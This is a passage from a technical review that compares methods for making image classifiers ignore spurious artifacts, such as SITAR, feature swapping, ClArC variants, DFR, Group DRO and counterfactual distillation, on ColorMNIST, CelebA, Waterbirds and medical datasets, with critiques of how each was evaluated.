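$$\ell+\alpha^2\sum_j v_j^2\Big(\lambda\|\mathbf J_j\|^2+\tfrac12\,\mathbf J_j^\top H\,\mathbf J_j+\tfrac12\sum_c g_c\,\frac{\partial^2f_c}{\partial z_j^2}\Big).$$

The part with $H$ also penalizes slopes, but it fades once the classifier is confident, because $H$ is then close to zero. The last part depends on curvature and can be negative, although Pal and colleagues call it a regularizer. For the correct class, $g_c$ is negative, so the loss falls if that class's score curves upward.

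Without the consistency term, SITAR did no better than ordinary training on ColorMNIST, even with strong noise. A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose the color axis has the value −1 for one color and +1 for the other, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.72. The noise then reverses the sign in only 8% of cases, so the noisy color still matches the label in about 83% of the training images, while shape matches it in 75% at best. A classifier trained only to predict the label should therefore still rely on color more than shape.

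The same example shows that the theorem, which assumes small noise, doesn't really cover this experiment. The tests of $\beta$ and $\lambda$ on ColorMNIST used $\alpha=1.0$, which on the color axis is almost as large as the difference between a typical digit and the average. If a class score is flat around −1 and +1 but jumps by 2 in between, the formula predicts no penalty, just as RR-ClArC's penalty misses such a step. But the actual noise crosses the jump 8% of the time, and the consistency term averages about 0.3. Success at $\alpha=1.0$ is therefore no evidence for the small-noise account. Later experiments with pretrained features used $\alpha=0.1$, where the formula should be more accurate.

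### Results on colored digits

Pal and colleagues varied how often the color matched the label in training and kept all other settings fixed. The table shows accuracy on test images with the same color pattern as the training images and on test images with that pattern reversed. A classifier that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy.

| Color matches label in training | Ordinary training, same pattern | Ordinary training, reversed | SITAR, same pattern | SITAR, reversed |
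|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74.4% | 73.8% | 68.8% | 69.9% |
| 70% | 73.8% | 66.7% | 69.7% | 70.2% |
| 90% | 83.2% | 27.3% | 72.1% | 71.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 0.0% | 70.8% | 70.3% |

The last row shows the most impressive result. SITAR classified reversed images about as well as the other images, even though the training set had no counterexamples, meaning images whose color contradicts the label. Two methods that look for counterexamples among images that are difficult for a classifier scored 0%, because there were none to find.

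Targeting was essential, since equally strong noise on every axis did not improve accuracy on reversed images. Accuracy also fell to about 10%, the level of ordinary training, when $\beta$ was small. Pal and colleagues conclude that SITAR needs disentangled axes, because color otherwise spreads over many axes and none of them gets a high score. This is plausible, but a small $\beta$ also lets the axes grow wider, which makes noise of a fixed size less effective. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

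An earlier method reached a similar accuracy by isolating the artifact. *Chroma-VAE* (Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) divides the latent axes of an autoencoder into a small block and a large one. The decoder uses both blocks, but a classifier trained at the same time receives only the small one. The easiest predictive feature tends to end up in the small block, while the large block encodes most of the other information the decoder needs. A second classifier, trained only on the large block, makes the final predictions. With a 90% color match, it classified 72.4% of reversed images correctly.

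That result came from a nearest-neighbor classifier, which assigns an image to the class of the most similar training images. According to Pal and colleagues, most of the robustness disappears with logistic regression or a small neural network, because the large block still contains the color at a reduced scale. A nearest-neighbor classifier mostly ignores small differences, but the other two classifiers can amplify them with large weights. SITAR leaves the artifact in the latent space and trains the classifier not to respond to it.

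### Results on photographs

For a harder test, Pal and colleagues trained on photographs without any counterexamples. In the CelebA hair-color task, for instance, every blond person in the training set was a woman and everyone else was a man. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, all the waterbirds were on water and all the landbirds on land. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

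| Task and artifact | Ordinary training | Chroma-VAE | SITAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, hair color and gender | 27.5% | 54.4% | 58.9% |
| CelebA, attractiveness and smiling | 15.3% | 53.1% | 61.0% |
| Waterbirds, species and background | 23.9% | 11.2% | 31.0% |

SITAR's gains over ordinary training on CelebA are large. Its lead over Chroma-VAE in hair color is less certain. The test set has only 180 blond men, and the Chroma-VAE figures for CelebA probably don't come from a new run, since they match those in the original paper. On Waterbirds, SITAR still did worse than chance in one group. Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues had expected trouble with this dataset because a whole background contains too much information to fit in a small block. Pal and colleagues also blame the difficulty of disentangling the background.

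More generally, such difficulty is to be expected because SITAR needs separate axes for properties that an autoencoder tends to combine. An artifact correlates with the class by definition, and therefore usually with the features that define the class. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a variational autoencoder can match correlated data perfectly only if its axes mix the correlated properties. For example, foot length and body height are correlated, but the autoencoder treats its axes as independent. With one axis for each property, it would generate tall people with tiny feet far too often, so a combined axis for overall size fits the data better. The researchers trained 4,260 models and found this mixing in practice. They could undo it with a few labels for the properties, but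 SITAR is meant for cases without such labels.

On Waterbirds, SITAR's worst-group accuracy rose from 31.0% to 87.3% when the researchers replaced the raw pixels with the output of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They take this as confirmation that the problem was disentangling pixels. But the second experiment also used larger images and the standard training set, which includes counterexamples. Ordinary training's accuracy rose almost as much, from 23.9% to 72.6%, so better features for SITAR can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also chose among versions of the model by worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires artifact labels for those images.

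With pretrained features, SITAR's lead over other methods was small. Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a network once and then again with more weight on the images it misclassified, reached 86.7% on Waterbirds. On CelebA, SITAR and JTT both reached 81.1%, compared with 47.2% for ordinary training.

The last test was recognizing tumors in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals. The networks trained on images from three hospitals and were tested on images from the other two. SITAR reached 83.3% and ordinary training 81.6%. The gain of 1.6 points is smaller than SITAR's reported spread of 2.1 points, so it may be due to chance.

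### When the right feature predicts better

SITAR assumes that the artifact correlates with the label more strongly than any useful feature does. This holds in ColorMNIST because a quarter of the labels are wrong, so shape can match the label in only 75% of images, while color matches it in 90% or 100%.

In the version with a 100% match, the label is the color. The same images and labels could be used to train a network to tell red from green, with digit shape as the artifact. SITAR would train that network to ignore color and classify by shape. The data is the same for both tasks, so the method's success depends on the researchers wanting the feature that is less correlated with the label.

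The rows with a 50% and a 70% match are a partial test of the opposite case, because shape is the better predictor there. SITAR lost about four to six points of accuracy at 50% but gained 3.5 points on reversed images at 70%. Pal and colleagues explain that without a strong shortcut the scores are more even, so no axis gets much more noise than the others. This may depend on the task, though. No single visual property separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, so information about shape is spread over many axes with low scores.

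The outcome can be much worse if the useful feature has an axis to itself. Suppose two classes are equally common, a useful feature $x_1$ matches the class in 90% of images, and an artifact $x_2$ matches it in 70%. If both features take the values −1 and +1, their correlations with the class are $v_1=0.8$ and $v_2=0.4$. We also assume that the features are independent within each class. Consider a linear classifier that minimizes its squared error plus a penalty like SITAR's:

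$$\mathbb E\,(y-w_1x_1-w_2x_2)^2+\kappa\,(v_1^2w_1^2+v_2^2w_2^2).$$

Without the penalty, the weights are 0.75 for the useful feature and 0.16 for the artifact. The prediction follows the useful feature whenever the two disagree, so accuracy is 90% regardless of the artifact. With the penalty at $\kappa=10$, the weights are 0.10 and 0.14, so the prediction follows the artifact instead. In this example, the penalty causes the reliance on the artifact that it was meant to prevent. Accuracy falls to 70%, and to 30% if the artifact's correlation with the label reverses.

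Many of the artifacts that ClArC targets are weak predictors overall. In the earlier horse example, where only a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag, the tag's correlation with the class is 0.33. A useful feature that is right 90% of the time has a correlation of 0.8, so SITAR would give it noise with almost six times the variance of the tag's. SITAR is better suited to artifacts that appear in nearly every image of a class, which also leave ClArC few images to compare.

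Correlation is also an incomplete guide to what a network will use. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. They trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square, whose colors were each related to the class. When the circle was much larger, the network relied on it too heavily, even though the square was the better predictor. In a simpler setting, Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that a network preferred an easy feature with a predictivity of 0.8 to a difficult one with 0.9. In such cases the network has learned a shortcut, but someone judging by correlation may blame the right feature instead.

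*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose as its correlation with the correct label increased. This link between predictivity and availability gives SITAR's guess some support.

The score has another weakness when there are more than two classes. Pal and colleagues define it using a number for each class, so the result depends on the numbering. Suppose three equally common classes are numbered 1, 2 and 3, and only class 2 has a watermark. The watermark identifies its class perfectly, but its correlation with the class number is zero, so an axis that encodes the watermark would get no noise. Scoring each axis against each class separately would avoid this.

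### Swapping features between images

Other label-free methods look for the feature that a network learns most easily. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, train two encoders side by side, one for useful features and one for the artifact. The artifact encoder's loss emphasizes images that are already easy to classify, which encourages it to specialize in the easiest feature. The main encoder's loss gives an image more weight if the artifact branch gets it wrong. If $\ell_b$ and $\ell_i$ are the classification losses of the artifact branch and the main branch, the weight is

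$$W=\frac{\ell_b}{\ell_i+\ell_b}.$$

A red digit in a class that is mostly green gets a high weight, for example, because the artifact branch expects the wrong class.

After 10,000 training steps, the program starts shuffling the artifact features among the images in each batch. The main classifier must still predict an image's original class when its useful features are combined with another image's artifact features. Shuffling serves the same purpose as A-ClArC but needs no artifact labels or CAV. It also makes the counterexamples more varied, which an earlier experiment by Lee and colleagues found important. A network trained with few but varied counterexamples in each batch reached 78.0% on colored digits, while one trained with many repetitions of a smaller set reached 67.2%.

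When 1% of the colored digits were counterexamples, the full method raised accuracy from 52.1% to 81.7%. Shuffling from the start gave 72.3%, slightly less than the 74.0% without shuffling, because the two encoders had not yet separated the features.

Newer results are less favorable. *BiasEdit* (2026) compares feature swapping with ordinary training on four datasets. It chooses each model by its accuracy on validation images that share the training set's artifact, which is realistic when nobody has artifact labels. In BFFHQ, a set of faces, the class is age and the artifact is gender. In Dogs & Cats, the artifact is fur color. The table shows accuracy on counterexamples, with ordinary training first and feature swapping second.

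| Dataset | No counterexamples in training | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 0.6%, 0.8% | 37.8%, 25.2% | 76.8%, 85.7% |
| BFFHQ | 38.0%, 35.1% | 54.5%, 51.5% | 76.9%, 73.4% |
| Dogs & Cats | 20.0%, 23.8% | 27.3%, 33.7% | 56.6%, 47.8% |
| Waterbirds | 21.7%, 38.0% | 27.7%, 44.8% | 46.0%, 58.2% |

Swapping helped at every level only on Waterbirds. On the colored digits, it failed almost completely when there were no counterexamples. SITAR did best in this kind of case, though on an easier two-class version.

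The results depend heavily on how one chooses the model. Swapping's accuracy on colored digits rises from 25.2% to 72.5% if one picks the training stage with the highest test accuracy on counterexamples, as *BiasEdit* says several earlier papers did. When the Waterbirds training set has no counterexamples, the same choice raises accuracy on counterexamples from 38.0% to 72.4% but lowers it on ordinary images from 90.5% to 51.7%. This way of choosing also requires artifact labels.

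*BiasEdit* finds likely artifacts with a model that describes images in words, then uses an image editor to create counterexamples. With no real counterexamples in training, its accuracy on them was between 58% and 91% on the four datasets. Augmentation isn't always necessary. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) reports higher accuracy than feature swapping in nearly all its tests with unknown artifacts, without augmenting any data.

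*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) proposes another substitute for artifact labels. It selects the pairs of images from different classes that a pretrained encoder represents most similarly. If the encoder represents a city car and a country car similarly, they probably share a background or another irrelevant object. On UrbanCars, 94.8% of the selected pairs shared an artifact, compared with 18.1% of all pairs from different classes. The artifact doesn't have to be the best predictor of the class, but the dataset must contain counterexamples, because if every city car has a city background and every country car a country one, no pair from different classes can share a background.

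## How latent correction compares with other methods when data are scarce

Correcting a network requires some images that break the link between artifact and class, at least to check whether the correction worked. A small collection with a strong artifact has very few such images. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared five methods under these conditions. Only two of these, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, use a direction in the classifier's latent space.

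### Five tasks with few counterexamples

Each task has two classes and one artifact.

| Dataset | What the network should classify | Artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Whether a small red square is dark or bright | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Whether a person in a CelebA portrait is smiling | Opacity of an added watermark |
| Blond | Whether a person in a CelebA portrait is blond | Gender |
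| Camelyon17 | Whether tissue contains breast cancer metastases | Color cast of the hospital's images |
| Follicles | Whether an ovarian follicle has started growing, judged by its cell layers | Size of the follicle |

For the first four, the researchers drew 800 training and 200 validation images and made two versions of each dataset.

| Version | Class A, no artifact | Class A, artifact | Class B, no artifact | Class B, artifact |
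|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
| Asymmetric | 25% | 25% | 49% | 1% |

A group with 1% of the images has eight training images and two validation images. In the symmetric version, a network that uses only the artifact is right 98% of the time, so training does little to make it learn anything else. In the asymmetric version, the artifact alone gives 74% accuracy, so the network must also use the real feature to do better. Anders and colleagues designed ClArC for a similar situation, in which the artifact occurs in one class.

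Follicles is a real dataset of 1,507 images with a natural artifact, and the researchers did not change its group proportions. The smallest group makes up 7.8% of the images. The test set has only about 150 images in total, while the other datasets' test sets have at least 165 in every group and usually more than a thousand.

### Three alternatives to ClArC

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) keeps the feature extractor and retrains only the last layer, on a small dataset in which all combinations of class and artifact are equally common. It assumes that the network has already learned the useful features but gives them too little weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), which introduced the method, supports this with a test on Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. An ordinary network's worst-group accuracy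 rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, without retraining, when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain gray.

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, trains the whole network to do well on its worst group:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\mathbb E_{(\mathbf x,y)\in g}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(\mathbf x),y\big).$$

In practice, every group contributes to each training step, and a group's weight grows as long as its loss is high. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this weighting alone fails on a large network, because the network can memorize all its training images, and then no group has a high loss. When they added early stopping or a strong penalty on large network weights, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 points.

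DFR and Group DRO both work well with enough labeled data. In the 2022 tests, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on blond-hair classification in CelebA. Group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) creates the missing counterexamples. It is the method of Bender and colleagues that alters images with a generative model:

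1. Train a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, on the available images.
2. Use it to change each image just enough that the classifier changes its prediction.
3. Show the original and the altered image to a teacher, who decides whether the true class has changed.
4. If it hasn't, add the altered image to the training set under its original label.
5. Retrain the classifier.

Suppose a network takes an opaque watermark as a sign of smiling. The generator may then darken the watermark on a serious portrait and leave the mouth alone. The teacher does not accept the result as a smile, so the training set gains a serious face with an opaque watermark, a combination it lacked. In the experiments, a second network trained on unbiased data usually stood in for a human expert as the teacher.

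### Results with correct artifact labels

For each dataset, Delzer and Bender applied all five methods to the same biased ResNet-18. The first table shows average-group accuracy in percent. They used this measure to choose between versions of most corrected models.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 | 52.1 | 61.3 |
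| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 | 73.9 | 77.1 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 | 57.5 | 56.3 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 | 58.2 | 64.0 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 | 73.1 | 73.0 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 | 63.2 | 72.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 |
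| Follicles | 72.5 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 82.7 | 79.2 |

The average gain was 19 points for CFKD, 14 for RR-ClArC, 11 for P-ClArC, 7 for Group DRO and 4 for DFR. CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets and RR-ClArC on two. P-ClArC never came first, but it was the only ClArC method with a gain on every dataset.

The second table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD | DFR | Group DRO |
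|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 37.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 | 4.8 | 50.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 63.0 | 81.0 | 78.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 27.6 | 32.6 | 51.2 | 34.1 | 4.8 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 14.3 | 65.4 | 84.4 | 1.5 | 42.7 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 38.8 | 55.8 | 52.1 | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 55.8 | 66.1 | 67.9 | 41.8 | 43.0 |
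| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 45.9 | 23.0 | 53.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 65.3 | 54.9 | 36.2 | 60.5 | 75.6 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.7 |

By this measure, CFKD is only slightly ahead of RR-ClArC, averaging 63% against 61%. On the tissue images it did clearly worse than both ClArC methods, and in the asymmetric version it lowered worst-group accuracy. Only P-ClArC and RR-ClArC never lowered worst-group accuracy, though P-ClArC's gain on symmetric Blond was less than one percentage point.

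The ClArC methods did best on Squares and on the symmetric tissue images, where the artifact is brightness or color. Because only two numbers matter in Squares, the researchers could draw each network's decision boundary. Both ClArC methods moved it toward the ideal without lowering accuracy on the large groups. Group DRO also moved it, but the new boundary was jagged and put some images from the large groups on the wrong side.

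Blond was the hardest case for every method except CFKD. A network recognizes gender from beards, makeup, hairstyles and more, and a single direction may not cover all of these. The CAV is also hard to estimate from so few images. Suppose the artifact shifts the activations by a vector of length 8, and each of 512 neurons varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging eight images leaves an error of $1/\sqrt8$ per neuron, so the error vector over all 512 neurons has a length of about $\sqrt{512/8}=8$. This is as long as the shift, so the cosine between the estimated and true directions is only about 0.71. With 100 images it would be about 0.96.

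Delzer and Bender say the eight images were probably a problem for P-ClArC. But this can't be the whole explanation, because asymmetric Blond has 200 training images of men and 200 of women in the non-blond class, which is plenty for a CAV, and the gain there was just as small.

DFR was the method most vulnerable to scarce data. It needs equal groups, so the smallest group sets the size of all of them. On Squares, this left the last layer only 32 images to learn from, and the network had mostly memorized them. On Follicles it had 372 images, which the network didn't yet classify perfectly, and DFR gained ten points. DFR may also have failed on Squares because the network discarded useful features before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out that this can happen in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. They retrain a classifier on selected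 features from all layers and report significantly better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### What it costs to get the labels from SpRAy

All the methods except CFKD need artifact labels. The researchers repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, which groups images by their heatmaps. SpRAy produced no usable labels on four of the nine datasets, including both versions of Blond. The table shows average-group accuracy on the other five, first with correct labels and then with SpRAy's.

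| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1, 52.1 | 61.3, 64.2 | 78.6, 76.1 | 79.6, 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9, 68.8 | 77.1, 76.8 | 85.2, 76.2 | 92.4, 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5, 54.0 | 56.3, 59.6 | 65.9, 64.6 | 68.7, 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8, 77.5 | 81.0, 77.0 | 81.5, 76.5 | 75.1, 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7, 76.1 | 79.2, 73.5 | 76.6, 78.3 | 79.8, 68.8 |

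P-ClArC and RR-ClArC each lost about three points on average, but RR-ClArC lost more than ten points on two datasets, and on Follicles it scored below the uncorrected network. These averages leave out the datasets where SpRAy failed completely, so they understate the loss.

The labels were nearly perfect for Squares and poor for most small groups elsewhere. On the Smiling portraits, SpRAy put 30 images into a group that has ten, and only six of the 30 belonged there. Sometimes it found a different pattern. In the tissue images it picked out a black bar that appeared in only one class, and in Blond it often sorted the portraits by background color. Either pattern might be a real artifact that nobody had planned, but finding it did not help correct the intended one.

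Even the usable labels required a lot of human work. Automatic clustering almost never gave good groups, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional maps of the heatmaps. They knew which artifact they were looking for and doubt that someone who didn't could have produced the same labels.

### Why two validation images are not enough

Some of the differences in the last table are more likely to come from the choice of settings than from the labels. SpRAy's labels for Squares were almost all correct, yet P-ClArC lost nine points on the asymmetric version and RR-ClArC gained seven on the symmetric one. Users of P-ClArC must choose a layer, a class and a kind of CAV, and users of RR-ClArC must also choose a penalty strength. They normally try many combinations and keep the one that does best on the validation images.

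If the validation images share the artifact, the wrong model scores higher on ordinary accuracy. In the symmetric version, a network that uses only the artifact gets 98% of the validation images right, while one that ignores the artifact and recognizes the real feature 90% of the time gets 90% right.

Average-group accuracy avoids this mistake but depends heavily on just four images. The validation groups have 98, 2, 2 and 98 images, and each group counts for a quarter of the result. Misclassifying one image from a small group therefore lowers the result by 12.5 points, compared with about a quarter of a point for one from a large group.

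Searching through many settings makes this worse. Suppose a badly corrected network classifies 30% of the images in the asymmetric version's one small group correctly. That group has two validation images, so the network gets both right with probability $0.3^2=9\%$. If one tries 20 equally bad settings and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets both right is $1-0.91^{20}\approx85\%$. A well-corrected network that is right 80% of the time gets both right in only 64% of cases, so the search can easily select a bad setting instead. The errors are not really independent, since every setting starts from the same network, but a search can also cover more than 20 settings. P-ClArC's 13 layers, two classes and two kinds of CAV already give 52 combinations.

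This is roughly what happened. For asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC's validation accuracy was highest at the first layer, but its test accuracy was highest at the sixth. On Follicles, the search with correct labels selected a CAV from a support vector machine and reached 76.6%, while a signal-CAV with otherwise identical settings would have reached 81.1%. For RR-ClArC on the Smiling portraits with SpRAy's labels, the model that ranked twelfth in validation would have done about as well on the test set as the best one with correct labels, so the CAV was evidently good enough and the error was in choosing the model.

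DFR and Group DRO suffered less because they have few settings to search. CFKD avoids the small groups and uses feedback accuracy, the share of altered validation images whose new class the teacher accepts. This share rises as the network learns to use the real feature, because changing its prediction then requires changing that feature. *NeuronTune* (2025) proposes another criterion that needs no artifact labels. It measures how clearly the dimensions that carry the bias differ from the others in a network's latent space. Delzer and Bender did not test it, and they conclude that better criteria for scarce data are still missing.

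### How far these results apply to latent augmentation

The study is less informative about latent augmentation than about latent correction in general, because it has no results for A-ClArC, the version that adds the artifact at random. The researchers treated A-ClArC as nearly identical to P-ClArC, so the tables don't show how well it performs with eight counterexamples.

The artifacts also differ from those that ClArC was built for. Background brightness and watermark opacity vary continuously, and the researchers split them at the midpoint to get yes/no labels. A watermark with an opacity of 0.49 counts as absent and one of 0.51 as present, although they look the same. A timestamp or a bandage would probably be easier for both SpRAy and a CAV to handle.

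Several choices affect the ranking of the methods. Sidney Bender helped develop CFKD, and both authors of the study also co-wrote the 2025 paper on it. CFKD's teacher was a network that had learned the task from unbiased data, an advantage that no other method had. But the other methods received perfect artifact labels, so Bender and colleagues reasonably see the comparison as unfair to CFKD. A human teacher might do better or worse than that network. DFR was at a disadvantage because its inventors recommend retraining on images that the network hasn't seen, and the study had none to spare. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to repair one that had already memorized its training images.

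The 2025 paper can't serve as a second, independent test, because nearly all its figures match the study's. The notable exception is DFR, for which it reports 71.9% on Camelyon17 and 73.3% on Follicles, compared with 63.2% and 82.7% in the study. Differences of about nine points for the simplest method suggest that smaller gaps between methods mean little. The study also used only one type of network and one artifact at a time, and its authors ask readers to treat the results as practical trends, not a ranking.

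### Changing the image instead of the activations

CFKD's lead depends on the quality of its generator. Bender and colleagues tried four ways of altering the images and measured average-group accuracy on the symmetric datasets.

| Way of altering images | Squares | Smiling | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (uncorrected) | 51.1% | 51.4% | 55.3% |
| SCE | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.7% |
| ACE | 51.1% | 79.4% | 55.3% |
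| FastDiME | 88.1% | 60.6% | 50.8% |
| DiME | 51.1% | 62.1% | 48.4% |

Only SCE, the group's own method, worked on all three. The teacher matters as much. On Squares, the classifier improved when the teacher was a human, an unbiased network or a program that checked which pixels had changed, but its accuracy fell to chance when the teacher answered at random. Random variations from the same diffusion model, without a teacher, helped on Squares and Smiling but had no effect on the other three datasets. The gain from CFKD also shrinks when the classifier starts from better features. With UNI, a large network trained on pathology images, CFKD raised accuracy on Camelyon17 from 70.6% to 75.2%, and DFR reached 73.6%.

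CFKD still works when the training data contain no counterexamples. DFR and Group DRO can't be used in that case, and the ClArC methods need at least one class that has images both with and without the artifact.

One can also make the counterexamples by editing a generator's latent code, the list of numbers from which it produces an image. Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, did this for portraits with a generative adversarial network (GAN). They fitted two linear classifiers to the latent codes, one for the target attribute, such as wearing a hat, and one for the attribute to be balanced, such as glasses. Let $\mathbf w_t$ and $\mathbf w_g$ be their weight vectors, scaled to length 1, $b_g$ the second classifier's constant, and $\rho=\mathbf w_g\cdot\mathbf w_t$. Each code $\mathbf z$ then gets a partner

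$$\mathbf z'=\mathbf z-\frac{2\,(\mathbf w_g\cdot\mathbf z+b_g)}{1-\rho^2}\,(\mathbf w_g-\rho\,\mathbf w_t).$$

The last factor is perpendicular to $\mathbf w_t$, so the "hat" score stays the same while the "glasses" score changes sign. For example, with $\mathbf w_t=(1,0)$, $\mathbf w_g=(0.6,0.8)$ and $b_g=0$, the code $(1,0.5)$ has a glasses score of 1. Its partner, $(1,-2)$, has a glasses score of −1 and the same hat score. The step gets longer as the two directions become more similar, by the same factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ that limits linear edits of a classifier's activations.

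The researchers added 160,000 such pairs to about as many real portraits and trained classifiers for 26 attributes. For the 14 attributes whose labels seemed consistent across genders, the gap between men and women in the rate of missed positives fell from 16.7 to 13.9 points, while average precision fell from 83.9% to 83.0%. Each gap is uncertain by about five points, so the result is modest. Adding generated images without their edited partners made the gap larger, because the generator had learned the same correlations as the classifier.

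The method did worst on strongly skewed attributes, where correction would be most needed if data were scarce. When more than 70% of an attribute's positive examples came from one gender, the gap was 23.9 points, compared with 14.9 for a method that learns a separate classifier for each gender. The corresponding share in the symmetric datasets above is 98%. A GAN also needs many training images, and this one was trained on the whole CelebA training set.

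If the artifact lies in the background, simple edits may be enough. In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg shuffled the pixels around the object and kept the label. Accuracy on photographs whose backgrounds came from another class rose from 47.5% to 53.3%. They also removed the object, filled the hole and trained the network not to predict the original class. Combining both edits with a penalty on gradients outside the object gave 55.5%. Shuffling needs no generator, but someone has to mark the object in each image.

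The methods differ in what people must supply and in what they can check afterward.

| Method | Labels or judgments | Computing cost | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-ClArC | Artifact labels for a sample of one class | One to two minutes per setting | The CAV, indirectly |
| RR-ClArC | The same | Sometimes over 200 passes, and a large search | The CAV, indirectly |
| DFR | Artifact labels for a balanced set | A few passes over the last layer | The images in the balanced set |
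| Group DRO | Artifact labels for all images | Hundreds of passes, up to two hours | The group labels |
| CFKD | A judgment on each altered image | The highest in the study | Every altered image |
| Edited GAN codes | Labels for the target and the artifact | A GAN and 160,000 image pairs | Every image pair |

The times come from training sets of 800 to about 1,200 images. All the methods that use artifact labels also need them for validation. For CFKD, the study generated four altered versions of each of the 1,000 training and validation images, so a human teacher would have had to make up to 4,000 judgments, compared with 1,000 artifact labels.

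An advantage of working with images is that people can see the change. When Erogullari and colleagues added a necktie direction to a generator's internal representation, the mustaches that came with it were obvious, whereas the same entanglement would have gone unnoticed in a classifier's activations. But seeing a change only helps someone who can judge it. When CFKD failed on the asymmetric tissue images, Delzer and Bender looked through the altered pictures and found nothing wrong. They concluded that diagnosing the failure would have required expert knowledge of pathology.

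### Choosing a method by what one has

When artifact labels are reliable but there are only a handful of counterexamples, P-ClArC is a sensible first method to try. It is fast and improved results on every dataset in the study, but it has hurt performance on clean images elsewhere, so this has to be checked. RR-ClArC has more potential, but choosing its settings takes more validation images than are usually available in such cases. Fixing most settings in advance is better than searching hundreds of combinations with two images. A-ClArC is also an option, but there is no evidence of how it performs with data this scarce.

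Someone who has many counterexamples with artifact labels should try DFR before more elaborate methods. Around a hundred images per group were enough for a large gain on Follicles, and it is best to set them aside before training the original network. Group DRO is worth the longer training if retraining the last layer alone can't solve the problem. Any further counterexamples are probably more useful in the validation set than in the training set.

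Sometimes people can collect a small set of images without the artifact but can't label the artifact in the rest. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) trains a teacher network on the small clean set. A second network then learns from all the images and is penalized at several layers for departing from the teacher's class probabilities. On chest X-rays, skin photographs and synthetic brain scans, the second network often did about as well as one trained on unbiased data.

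CFKD is the strongest candidate when a good image generator and an expert are both available, especially if the artifact is unknown or the data contain no counterexamples. The expert should look at a few dozen altered images before anyone commits to thousands. If a generator and artifact labels are available but an expert is not, edited latent codes are an option, provided that the imbalance is moderate.

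An expert without a generator can label artifacts, mark the relevant part of each image or find more counterexamples. With no generator, expert or artifact labels, the only options left are methods such as SITAR, which pick out a likely artifact by its correlation with the class. Testing whether that choice is right requires at least one labeled counterexample.
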